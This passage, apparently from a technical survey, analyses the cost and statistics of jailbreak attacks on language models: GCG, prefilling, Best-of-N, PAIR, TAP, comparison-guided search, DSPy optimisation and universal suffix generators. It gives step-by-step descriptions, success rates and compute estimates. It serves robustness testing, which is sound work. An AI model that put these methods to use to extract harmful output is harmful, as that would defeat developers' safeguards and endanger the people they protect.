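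The oldest measurement fits the formula well. If the target was the 13-billion-weight Vicuna model on which the same comparison timed PAIR, a full search took about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the A100 ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second, a third of its maximum. At that speed, a full search on a model with 8 billion weights would take 67 minutes, five times as long as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed.

Early stopping probably explains much of that gap. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ended a search once the model would produce the target opening unaided, or after 100 steps without a better candidate. They also used suffixes of at most 10 tokens instead of 20, but on a 100-token text this saves only about a tenth of the computation. Some searches ran on H100s, and they converted those hours to A100-hours by factors of 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the model. Their total leaves out failed runs, cancelled runs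 and development work, which a developer would also have to pay for.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that one program took two and a half times as long as another because of software differences alone. The slower program, nanoGCG, reached about the same final loss, so the extra time did not improve the search. They attribute the gap to engineering details, such as nanoGCG's repeated clearing of the GPU's memory cache.

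The searches in the table that used the least compute were also weak attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, GCG succeeded about as often as the plain request with no attack. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think that early stopping may have hurt it slightly, and that developers have probably trained newer models to resist GCG. They had far more success with prefilling. The attacker writes an agreeable opening directly into the model's turn and lets the model continue, which requires either the weights or an API that allows it. At least one of three simple openings succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma-7B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 99% with Qwen3-8B. Generating and judging all the answers took about 7 A100-hours. For these models, that was a much better use of compute than the 64 hours of searching for a suffix that would induce such an opening.

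### Why the cost suits large tests badly

The compute needed for per-prompt optimisation grows in proportion to the number of behaviours, so a test of 2,000 behaviours takes ten times as much as a test of 200. This limits what researchers test. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG on only the first 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests because of the compute required, but tried prefilling on all 520. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four models, with three seeds. Even with only 15 harmful instructions, this took 2,520 runs, or up to 525 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. They mainly ranked the methods by the loss reached, which gives more information per run than a yes-or-no verdict. A success rate from 15 instructions would be very imprecise.

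The cost stays linear because each search starts afresh. Reusing earlier results can reduce it, as Jia and colleagues' borrowed starting suffix did.

Each new version of a model requires a full new search, because the search depends on the model's weights, though some old prompts may still work. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts with GCG on publicly released models, then tried them on versions that had been trained further for particular tasks. Prompts from a version's own parent model worked significantly more often than prompts from unrelated models. A developer can therefore rerun old prompts, which takes little more than generating and judging the answers. This shows whether old weaknesses remain, but it can't find new ones. If the developer trained the new version to refuse those prompts, rerunning them will make it look safer than it is, and only a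 new search can correct this.

Results also vary between runs and between papers. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published success rates for GCG on AdvBench with the same Llama 2 model: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They suspect the differences come from randomness in the search, though differences in judges and settings may matter as much. Running more seeds would reduce the random variation, but each seed adds a full set of searches. The tester must also divide a fixed budget between long searches and repeated ones, and the split can affect the result. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

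By the formula, a model with 400 billion weights would need 50 times as much computation as one with 8 billion, or about 43,000 GPU-hours for the 3,000 searches. Larger models also need more memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB for the weights alone, and the largest A100 has 80 GB. The tester must then spread the model over several GPUs or store the weights less precisely. A search on a smaller model can use less than Robey's 72 GB if the program tests the candidates in smaller batches. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG on a 12-billion-weight model with 48 GB.

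Newer methods are faster but follow a similar pattern. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes a per-prompt search that averaged 5.3 minutes for Mistral-7B and 37.1 minutes for Llama-3-70B. Size explains only part of the difference, since Llama-3-8B took 16.3 minutes, three times as long as the similarly sized Mistral-7B. The search stops when it succeeds, so a model that is harder to attack takes longer to test. Adding a guard model, a second model that screens for harmful content, raised the time for Llama-3-8B to 27.3 minutes.

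Testers can save money by shortening the search, but then a low success rate may only mean that the search was too short. Ehghaghi and colleagues limited GCG to 10 steps of 128 candidates, and needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours to test one model on 200 behaviours. By the formula, searching on all 200 behaviours at these settings takes about as much computation as searching on one at the original settings. The researchers wanted to see how risk grows with computation. Short searches can show the start of that growth, but they are poor evidence of how well a model would resist a full search. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn of "a false sense of security" when standard tests leave out stronger published attacks.

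### How many behaviours a success rate needs

The behaviours in a test stand for a much larger range of harmful requests. If the tester draws n behaviours at random from that range and the attack succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate for the whole range. An interval of about two standard errors on either side will contain the true rate in 95% of such tests. For a measured rate of 50%, with one search per behaviour at the 17 minutes calculated above:

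| Behaviours | 95% interval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 14 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 29 |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 57 |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 286 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many behaviours, and therefore four times as much computation.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, because both measured rates have sampling error. If both rates are near 50% and a developer draws a separate sample for each version, a 95% interval of plus or minus five points for the difference requires about 770 behaviours per version, or 220 GPU-hours each. Testing both versions on the same behaviours usually reduces this number, because a behaviour that is hard to elicit from one version is often hard to elicit from the other.

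The simple formula fails when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all 100 behaviours, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the tester knew that the attack could never work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore uses the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For no successes in 100 tries, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, so an attack that never worked in the test might still work on one request in thirty.

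*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson confidence intervals for attacks on models that accept images, using 100 prompts per model. Its best attack on Gemini-3.5-Flash succeeded 85% of the time (interval 76.7% to 90.7%). Three other attacks reached 84%, 81% and 81%, so the test gives little reason to prefer any of the four on that model.

Extra seeds are no substitute for extra behaviours. *The Great Pretender* tested 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and used all 5,000 results as n. This is correct only if results on the same prompt are independent. At the other extreme, if the prompt alone decided the result, the four extra seeds would add nothing and the interval should be more than twice as wide. In general, with m seeds per behaviour and a correlation r between results on the same behaviour, nm runs are worth

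nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. In the campaign above, each version gets 600 searches. If r is 0.5, they are worth only 300.

These intervals also leave out the judge's errors. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) adds the judge's error rate for that attack to each side as an error bar. A judge that grades 90% of answers correctly adds ten points each way, as much as the sampling error from 100 behaviours. This is a worst case, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel out, but running more searches doesn't reduce the judge's error.

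### Searching hard on one behaviour

The objections to per-prompt optimisation are much weaker if the tester wants to know whether anyone can make a model help with one especially dangerous task. The tester then has no rate to estimate, and a long, compute-intensive search may be the right test.

Suppose a GCG search on this task has a 1% chance of success from any starting point. With three seeds, the campaign would miss the weakness 97% of the time. An attacker with ten GPU-days could run about 840 full searches on a model with 8 billion weights. If the searches were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.02%. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the ten GPU-days would cost $480, which would not stop a serious attacker who had the weights.

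Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computational effort needed to break a system. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require too much computation for realistic attackers. For most threats that worry developers, a few GPU-days per behaviour is far too little to meet that aim, so a developer who publishes a model's weights should expect attackers to search harder for ways to elicit the worst behaviours than a broad test does.

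A company that trains models could easily afford the broad test as well. At the same price, 860 GPU-hours cost about $1,700, although testing a model with 400 billion weights would cost nearer $86,000. However, other methods may cover more behaviours, with more repeats, than separate GCG searches would for the same money. That argument is weaker for a single dangerous behaviour, but GCG should not be the only method there either. Even 840 failed searches would show only that GCG found nothing with that target opening and suffix length, and an attacker could try something else.

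## How black-box methods search without gradients

GCG uses a gradient to shortlist tokens and a loss to choose among them. A black-box attacker has neither, and a well-defended model refuses most harmful requests. Black-box methods differ mainly in how they use these refusals. The simplest methods ignore them and try again, while many others have a second model read the refusal and rewrite the prompt. A few obtain something close to a loss, either from output scores or by asking the target questions.

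### Templates and random variation

A template is a fixed text, such as a role-play set-up, with a gap for the request. Users wrote many of these by hand and shared them online. In the paper that introduced PAIR, Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most popular templates on 100 behaviours. On average, a template succeeded on 56% of behaviours with Vicuna, 20% with GPT-3.5, 3% with GPT-4 and none with Llama 2. Filters can also catch templates by their distinctive wording. Templates still work well against small open models. Ehghaghi and colleagues put each request through up to ten randomly chosen disguises from a set of eight and succeeded on 94% of HarmBench behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

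Best-of-N generates its own variations of a request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, shuffled characters, randomly changed capitalisation and altered some characters, while keeping each request readable. They sent up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests, stopping when a judge flagged an answer as harmful. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while 100 variations succeeded on 41% of requests.

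Varying a request works better than repeating it. On three models, trying 500 variations of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the plain request 500 times. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern among the variations that worked, and when they resent the successful text prompts, only about 30% of the answers were harmful. A Best-of-N success therefore shows that the model sometimes gives a harmful answer to a garbled request, but it doesn't usually provide a reliable prompt.

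For any one request, the chance that every variation fails shrinks exponentially with the number of variations, but the average of that chance over a whole test shrinks much more slowly because the hard requests remain. If each variation has a 10% chance of success on half the requests and a 0.1% chance on the rest, ten variations succeed on 33% of requests, 100 on 55%, and 1,000 on 82%. If every request had the average chance of about 5%, 100 variations would succeed on more than 99% of requests.

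Hughes and colleagues fitted the slow rise with a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of variations, and a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 variations, this predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. It consistently guessed too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and b grows slowly with N instead of staying fixed. Failures then disappear faster at large N than a power law fitted at small N predicts, which may be why the earlier forecasts were too low. Biroli predicted success rates at 10,000 variations from 100 or fewer, which could greatly reduce the number a tester has to run. However, the five models tested had only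 3 to 9 billion weights, and most of the experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access. Biroli did check that the structure of the proposed model also holds for changes to characters.

### PAIR's rewrite loop

PAIR uses three models: an attacker that writes prompts, the target, and a judge. One search goes as follows:

1. The tester gives the attacker model the behaviour, a persuasion strategy and some examples of how to respond. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
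2. The program sends the candidate to the target in a new conversation, so the target never sees earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the candidate and the target's answer, and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is "harmful", the search ends. Otherwise the program adds the candidate, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a revised prompt, and the loop returns to the second step.

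A refusal can contain much more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a developer has told a model not to reveal the ending of a detective novel. When asked who the murderer is, the model replies that it avoids spoilers for people who haven't finished the book. An attacker model can read this reply and write the next prompt as someone who has finished the book. GCG would not use the explanation, because it only measures the probability of a chosen opening to the reply.

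Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations, or streams, for each behaviour, with at most three prompts in each, so a search could use up to 90 queries. Their attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and their judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. They reported the average number of queries in successful searches only. If every failed search used all 90 queries, the total for each success is much higher:

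| Target | ASR | Queries in a successful search | Queries per success, counting failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |

PAIR also succeeded on 3% of behaviours against an early Claude model and on none against Claude 2. The last column matters more to a tester who runs the whole set, because nobody knows beforehand which searches will fail.

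The contribution of the rewriting is less clear. When Chao and colleagues let streams run for up to 12 rounds, most successes came at the first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. This suggests that PAIR benefits at least as much from starting many streams as from refining any one of them. Removing the written assessments lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, and removing the examples lowered it to 76%.

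PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so perplexity filters have less effect on them than on GCG's suffixes. With Vicuna as the target, such a filter cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. With GPT-3.5 as the target, PAIR's success rate fell from 51% to 17%. Chao and colleagues reused prompts found without the filter, so an attacker who ran PAIR against the filtered model might do better.

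### Trees, populations and statistical predictions

PAIR continues each stream even if the attacker model has drifted off the subject. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses its queries more selectively. In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model, GPT-4 in the paper's tests, discards revisions that no longer ask for the same thing as the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

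On 50 AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded on 90% with GPT-4 using an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% using 40. With GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% using 16 queries and PAIR on 78% using 40. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the branching and repeated the search 40 times to compensate, the success rate with GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they instead removed the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Without this check, off-topic prompts can displace useful ones from the ten best prompts that the search keeps.

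These counts include only queries to the target. Every revision that TAP discards still uses computation by the attacker model and the evaluator, so TAP's savings in computation are smaller than its savings in queries. On Llama 2, TAP succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR on none.

Evolutionary methods score a population of prompts, keep the best, and alter or combine those to make new ones. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes an early genetic algorithm of this kind as a black-box version of GCG's search for one text that works on many requests. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) borrows from fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of altered inputs. It picks a jailbreak from a collection, mutates it and tests the result. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that it needs working jailbreaks to start from.

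Random changes to words mostly produce nonsense, so newer versions of evolutionary search have a language model suggest the mutations, as Nasr and colleagues did in their search attack. Evolutionary search also needs a graded score. If the judge returns only yes or no, all the failed prompts tie, and the program can't tell which ones to keep. *REPRO* and *RedDarwin*, both from October 2026, use evolutionary search for red-teaming, the latter against frontier models.

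Bayesian optimisation suits a tester who has a large pool of possible prompts and too few queries to try them all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used it to find as many different failures as possible, without a fixed list of behaviours. A classifier scores each answer from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as offensive. From the scores so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score of every untested prompt and how uncertain the prediction is. Prompts with similar meanings get similar predictions. The program then tests the prompt with the highest expected improvement,

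EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where f(x) is the unknown score of prompt x, f⁺ is the score to beat and E means the average over the predicted possibilities.

Suppose the score to beat is −0.1. One prompt has a predicted score of −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has the higher predicted score but will almost certainly fall short of −0.1, so its expected improvement is only 0.00004. The second has an expected improvement of about 0.08, so the program tests it. This moves the search into areas where the predictions are uncertain.

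Lee and colleagues also lower the score of prompts that resemble failures already found, and they cap the score to beat at the threshold for offensiveness. Both steps make the search look for new failures instead of worse versions of the same one. With a variant that also replaces words in the prompts, they found more than three times as many failures as with the baseline methods, and the failures were more diverse. They tested it on BlenderBot, an older chat model, with a limit of 20,000 queries. Safety-trained models fail far less often, which would leave the Gaussian process with fewer high scores to learn from.

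### Random search on output scores

With grey-box access, the attacker can measure progress even while the model refuses. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) starts from a hand-written template, sometimes adapted to the target, and adds a suffix. A program changes some of the suffix's tokens at random, gets the log-probability of an agreeable first word from the API, and keeps the change only if that log-probability rises. Restarting the search several times reduces the risk of getting stuck.

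Random search has almost the same goal as GCG, but it proposes changes at random instead of using the gradient to shortlist them. More of its proposals are useless, though starting from a good template partly makes up for this. Claude models don't return log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling or prompts found on other models.

### Asking the target to compare two inputs

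In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (October 2025) replaced the missing scores with the target's own comparisons. At each step, their program changes part of a suffix at random, then prompts the target to judge whether the old or new input comes closer to the attack's goal. If the target picks the new one, the search continues from there.

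Asking for a rating from 1 to 100 works poorly because a search consists of many small improvements, and a small improvement rarely changes the rating. Zhang and colleagues tested such ratings on an open model that reads images, where they could compare the ratings with the true output scores. While an attack gradually changed a picture, the model's stated confidence that it showed a dog took only a few values, mostly 0, 5 and 95. If a change raises the true probability of success from 1% to 2%, both versions will probably be rated 0. To accept or reject a change, the program only needs to know which version is better, so a comparison is enough.

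The model's comparisons were often wrong, but the errors did little harm. When it wrongly preferred the new picture, the two were nearly equal. More often it rejected a real improvement, which slows the search without undoing its progress. Models also tend to treat a comparison as harmless, but may refuse to rate a harmful prompt.

For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and allowed 200 queries for each:

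| Target | Before the search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons | Average queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

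Their text gives success rates of at least 98% for all models, but the result for Claude Sonnet 4 was 40%. The searches also started from suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues had tailored to particular models, which probably explains why some needed only five or six queries. Random changes to about 20 tokens would seldom succeed so quickly from an arbitrary suffix.

Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare more accurately. Their image experiments support this within the Qwen family, where the attack fooled the model with 7 billion weights on 21% of pictures and the one with 72 billion on 47%. The smallest Qwen model always chose whichever picture came first. But the attack fooled Claude Haiku 3.5 more often than the larger Claude Opus 4, at 46% against 26%. Capability seems to be necessary for the attack, but it doesn't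 alone determine how well the attack works. Some models also refuse to compare. GPT-4o mini consistently refused for jailbreaks, so the search had no comparisons to use.

### Training the attacker, and borrowing prompt optimisers

PAIR's attacker model improves only within one conversation, because its weights never change. Reinforcement learning changes them. The attacker model, which Nasr and colleagues call a policy, writes a batch of prompts, and each prompt x gets a reward R(x) based on the target's answer. A basic policy-gradient update then changes the attacker's weights in proportion to

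(R(x) − average reward) × ∇log π(x),

where π(x) is the probability that the attacker model writes x. Prompts with above-average rewards become more likely, and the rest become less so. The method does use a gradient, but only through the attacker model, whose weights the tester has. The target contributes nothing except the answer that earns the reward, so black-box access is enough.

This is still a search through possible texts, but the results are stored in the attacker's weights instead of a list of prompts. Training has trouble getting started on a hard target because, if every prompt in the batch fails and gets the same reward, the first factor is zero for all of them and the weights don't change. A graded reward helps, as it does in evolutionary search. Training also takes more compute than a few rounds of PAIR, but a trained attacker can then write prompts for new requests.

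Testers can also use tools made for ordinary application development, such as DSPy, a programming framework for applications built on language models. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) describes how DSPy's optimisers adjust the instructions or worked examples in a prompt to raise a score the developer chooses. That score could be the accuracy of answers to customers, but the same software can also optimise a measure of harm.

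In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, a paper from a student workshop at the March 2026 EACL conference on computational linguistics, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) applied three DSPy optimisers to prompts from two collections, JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 1. For Qwen 3 8B, an open model, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.79. This average isn't an attack success rate, since it could come from many moderately dangerous answers. Some of the increase may also come from answers that GPT-5.1 overrates, because the optimisers worked directly to raise its rating. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker no longer needs specialised software.

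### What one step costs

For one step of PAIR, Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the forward passes of all three models:

2N_T L_T + 2N_A L_A + 2N_J L_J FLOPs,

where N and L are again weights and tokens, and T, A and J stand for the target, attacker and judge. Their 8-billion-weight judge reads about 2,000 tokens, while the target's answers average between 180 and 320. Suppose that the target also has 8 billion weights and writes 250 tokens, and that an attacker model with 7 billion weights reads and writes 800 tokens in all, which is an assumption:

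| Model | Calculation | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 250 | 4.0 × 10¹² | 8% |
| Attacker | 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 800 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 24% |
| Judge | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 2,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 68% |
| Total | | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 100% |

The judge uses eight times as much computation as the target. The attacker model would have to process about 2,300 tokens to match the judge, which could happen in later rounds if it rereads the whole conversation. If the target had 400 billion weights, its share of the computation would rise to 82%.

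A PAIR search that uses all 90 queries takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs at these sizes, roughly 1% of a full GCG search. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, but 10,000 variations with a judge scoring every answer would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, nearly as much as GCG. Most of the answers are plain refusals, so checking for refusal phrases first, which takes little compute, could avoid most of the judging.

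Some of the totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues publish are lower than their formula gives for a single step. For the version of Tulu 3 without safety training, they report that PAIR takes 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, a third of what the formula gives for the judge alone. They may have counted the judge's compute differently in those results, so the formula is a better guide to the parts of a step than to the published totals.

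Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and $0.026 in API fees per success. They measured this in 2023 or 2024, using Mixtral to attack Vicuna, and API prices from that time don't indicate today's. Vicuna was the easiest target they tested. Even at the same price per query, a success against GPT-4 would have cost over five times as much, counting failed searches.

### Where these searches fail

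Repeated attempts can be too similar. When Chao and colleagues let PAIR's conversations run past 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself, and the success rate fell. Role-play prompts alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna, so a model trained specifically against role-play might look much safer than it is. More queries don't solve this if the attacker model keeps producing similar prompts. The tester has to vary the strategies, or penalise similarity as Lee and colleagues do.

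The result also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself, and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues think that GPT-3.5's safety training made it less useful for writing attacks, and that open models are easier to keep to the required format. A low success rate may therefore mean that the target is robust, or that the attacker model refused to write attacks or wrote unimaginative ones. Repeating the test with a different attacker can help distinguish these explanations.

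Judge errors do more harm during a search than in a final count. In a test on 100 examples, Llama Guard missed 47% of the harmful answers. When a judge makes this error during a PAIR search, the attacker model receives feedback that a working prompt failed, and it moves away from that prompt. False alarms stop the search too early. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged Best-of-N answer by hand and reclassified some as harmless. By then the search on those requests had ended, so the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off, though further attempts might have raised them.

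Attackers who use somebody else's API face limits that a laboratory can ignore. At 60 queries a minute, PAIR's 90 queries take a minute and a half, but trying 10,000 variations of a single request takes almost three hours. A provider can also close an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for long runs of similar queries, which all these searches produce. Content filters can also interfere with the search. In a jailbreak-related task in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Microsoft Azure's content filter blocked so many prompts that DSPy could optimise only the examples, not the instructions.

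Hughes and colleagues had computing credits from Anthropic for their project, and their design allowed up to 1.6 million queries per model. An anonymous attacker might lose their account long before trying 10,000 variations. A developer can lift account restrictions to test its own model, but the measured success rate then leaves out any protection those restrictions provide.

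## Reusing one attack across many prompts and models

An attacker can avoid running a new search for every behaviour by building something reusable. One option is a universal suffix, a fixed text that works on many requests. Another is a generator, a language model that the attacker trains to write an attack for each new request. Attackers can also reuse prompts across models by optimising a prompt on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and sending it to a target whose weights they don't have.

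*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) formulates searching for a separate suffix for each request, finding one universal suffix, and training a suffix generator as three minimisation problems. L(x, s) is the loss for request x with suffix s, and g(x) is the suffix that the generator produces for x.

| Attack | What the attacker minimises | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
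| Separate search | L(x, s) for one request | The suffix s, again for every request |
| Universal suffix | The sum of L(x, s) over the training requests | A single suffix s |
| Generator | The sum of L(x, g(x)) over the training requests | The weights of g |

Unlike a universal suffix, a generator can fit its wording to each request. Paulus and colleagues call training the generator amortised optimisation because it spreads the computation needed for searching over all later requests.

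### One suffix for many requests

GCG needs only a small change to produce a universal suffix. At each step, the program averages the gradients from all the training requests, draws up its shortlists from the average, and computes each candidate's loss on every request. It keeps the candidate with the lowest average loss. With M training requests, the search costs M times as much as a search for one:

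cost of a universal search ≈ M × T × (B + 3) × 2NL FLOPs.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis optimised a universal suffix on 25 AdvBench requests for each of their three open models, then tested it on the next 100. The three searches took 16 A100-hours in total. Searching separately for each of the 25 requests on each model would also have taken 16 A100-hours, at the average speed of their separate searches. The universal search therefore saved compute only on requests beyond the 25 used for training.

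### How many prompts it takes to break even

Suppose that a reusable attack costs F to build and r to apply to one prompt, and that a separate search costs c per prompt. The two approaches cost the same at

n* = F / (c − r)

prompts, and reuse is cheaper beyond that. For a universal suffix, r is practically zero, because the tester has to generate and judge an answer under either method. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's figures give:

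| Target | Universal suffix (A100-hours) | One separate search (A100-hours) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 0.18 | 33 prompts |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.24 | 17 prompts |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0.22 | 27 prompts |

The published hours are rounded, so the break-even for Llama-3.1-8B could be from 14 to 19 prompts. On a test of 200 behaviours, the universal suffix for that model takes 4 hours and separate searches take 48. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also tried growing the suffix one token at a time and optimising it again at each length, which took 34 to 42 hours per model and raises the break-even to between 155 and 222 prompts.

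These numbers treat both attacks as equally successful. If a separate search succeeds on a share p₁ of behaviours and the universal suffix on a share p₂, their costs per success are c/p₁ and F/(n × p₂). These are equal at

n = (F / c) × (p₁ / p₂).

A universal suffix that works half as often therefore needs twice as many prompts to break even. Paulus and colleagues report an average of 5.6 hours for a universal GCG suffix and 20.6 minutes for a separate search, which gives a break-even of 16 prompts before the correction. Their success rates change it a great deal:

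| Target | ASR, separate searches | ASR, universal suffix on new requests | Corrected break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 97% | 17 prompts |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 46% | 35 prompts |
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 37% | 44 prompts |
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 1% | 390 prompts |

The last row is very rough, since 1% of the 104 test requests is a single success. It still shows that a universal suffix can have few successes against a well-defended model for the compute it takes.

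Other researchers found no such loss. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's universal suffixes generally succeeded more often than their separate searches, perhaps because a search on one request "overfits" to it. But on two of the three models, their separate searches had done no better than the plain request, so they were easy to beat. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) tested both methods on Llama 2 with the same 30 requests. Separate searches succeeded on 20% and a universal suffix on 23%, which is no real difference. The loss from using a universal suffix seems to depend mainly on how good the separate search was.

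### Training a generator on the results of searches

Liao and Sun first found that many of the candidate suffixes GCG discards would have worked. When they tried every candidate on Llama 2 instead of only the best, the success rate rose from 20% to 77%, with an average of 12,000 working suffixes per request. Some low-loss suffixes failed because the first token of the wanted opening was still improbable, even though the rest of the opening was not, so the model started with a refusal and continued it.

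These discarded suffixes became training data for AmpleGCG. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests and kept a suffix only if the model's answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals and a trained classifier classified it as harmful. They had suffixes that worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna for 318 of the requests. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a stronger version, reports that the original training set included 200 successful suffixes for each request. Liao and Sun then trained a copy of Llama 2 to write a suffix for a given request. To attack a new request, they generated many suffixes with a sampling method that favours variety and tried them all.

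They tested it on 100 requests that were not in the training set, with Llama 2 as the target:

| Attack | ASR | Time for 100 requests | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG, lowest-loss suffix | 1% | 122 hours | 122 hours |
| Separate GCG, every candidate | 16% | 122 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Universal GCG, one suffix | 39% | 6 hours | 9 minutes |
| Universal GCG, 257 suffixes | 94% | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
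| AmpleGCG, 200 suffixes per request | 99% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |

The comparison is biased against separate searches. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests because GCG had already failed on them, even with every candidate tested, so GCG could not have scored above 44%. Their 20% success rate on randomly chosen requests is a better estimate for ordinary GCG and implies about six hours per success.

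The six minutes also exclude the time needed to build the generator. At 1.22 hours per search, the 445 searches on Llama 2 would take about 540 A100-hours, before counting those on Vicuna or the training itself. On that count, the generator breaks even after 445 prompts, because building it took 445 of the searches it replaces. Correcting for success rates lowers the break-even point to about 350 prompts, if the comparison is with a GCG search that tests every candidate and succeeds 77% of the time. That is most of the 520 requests in AdvBench, so a generator like this saves time only for someone who will use it on hundreds of new requests.

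AmpleGCG's high success rate depends on many attempts, since on average only 11 of the 200 suffixes for each request worked. With so many attempts, even a few judge errors can inflate the rate. Requiring two judges to agree reduces this risk, though Liao and Sun acknowledge that some false positives remain. At the model sizes used earlier for PAIR, generating and judging 200 answers takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. That is 2% of the compute for a full GCG search, but nearly twice that of a PAIR search that uses all 90 queries.

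The generator worked on unfamiliar requests. With 1,000 suffixes per request, it succeeded on all 56 requests that GCG had failed on when run separately for each one. On MaliciousInstruct, which has other categories of harm and differently phrased requests, it had a 99% success rate with 200 suffixes per request, compared with 39% for one universal suffix.

### AdvPrompter

AmpleGCG learns from finished searches. Paulus and colleagues instead let the generator and the search improve together. Their generator, AdvPrompter, is a version of Llama 2 without chat training, and it writes suffixes in ordinary language. Training repeats two steps:

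1. For each training request, a search builds a suffix one token at a time. AdvPrompter proposes 48 possible next tokens, and the search measures how much each raises the target's probability of an agreeable opening, with a penalty for unnatural text. It keeps four partial suffixes at a time.
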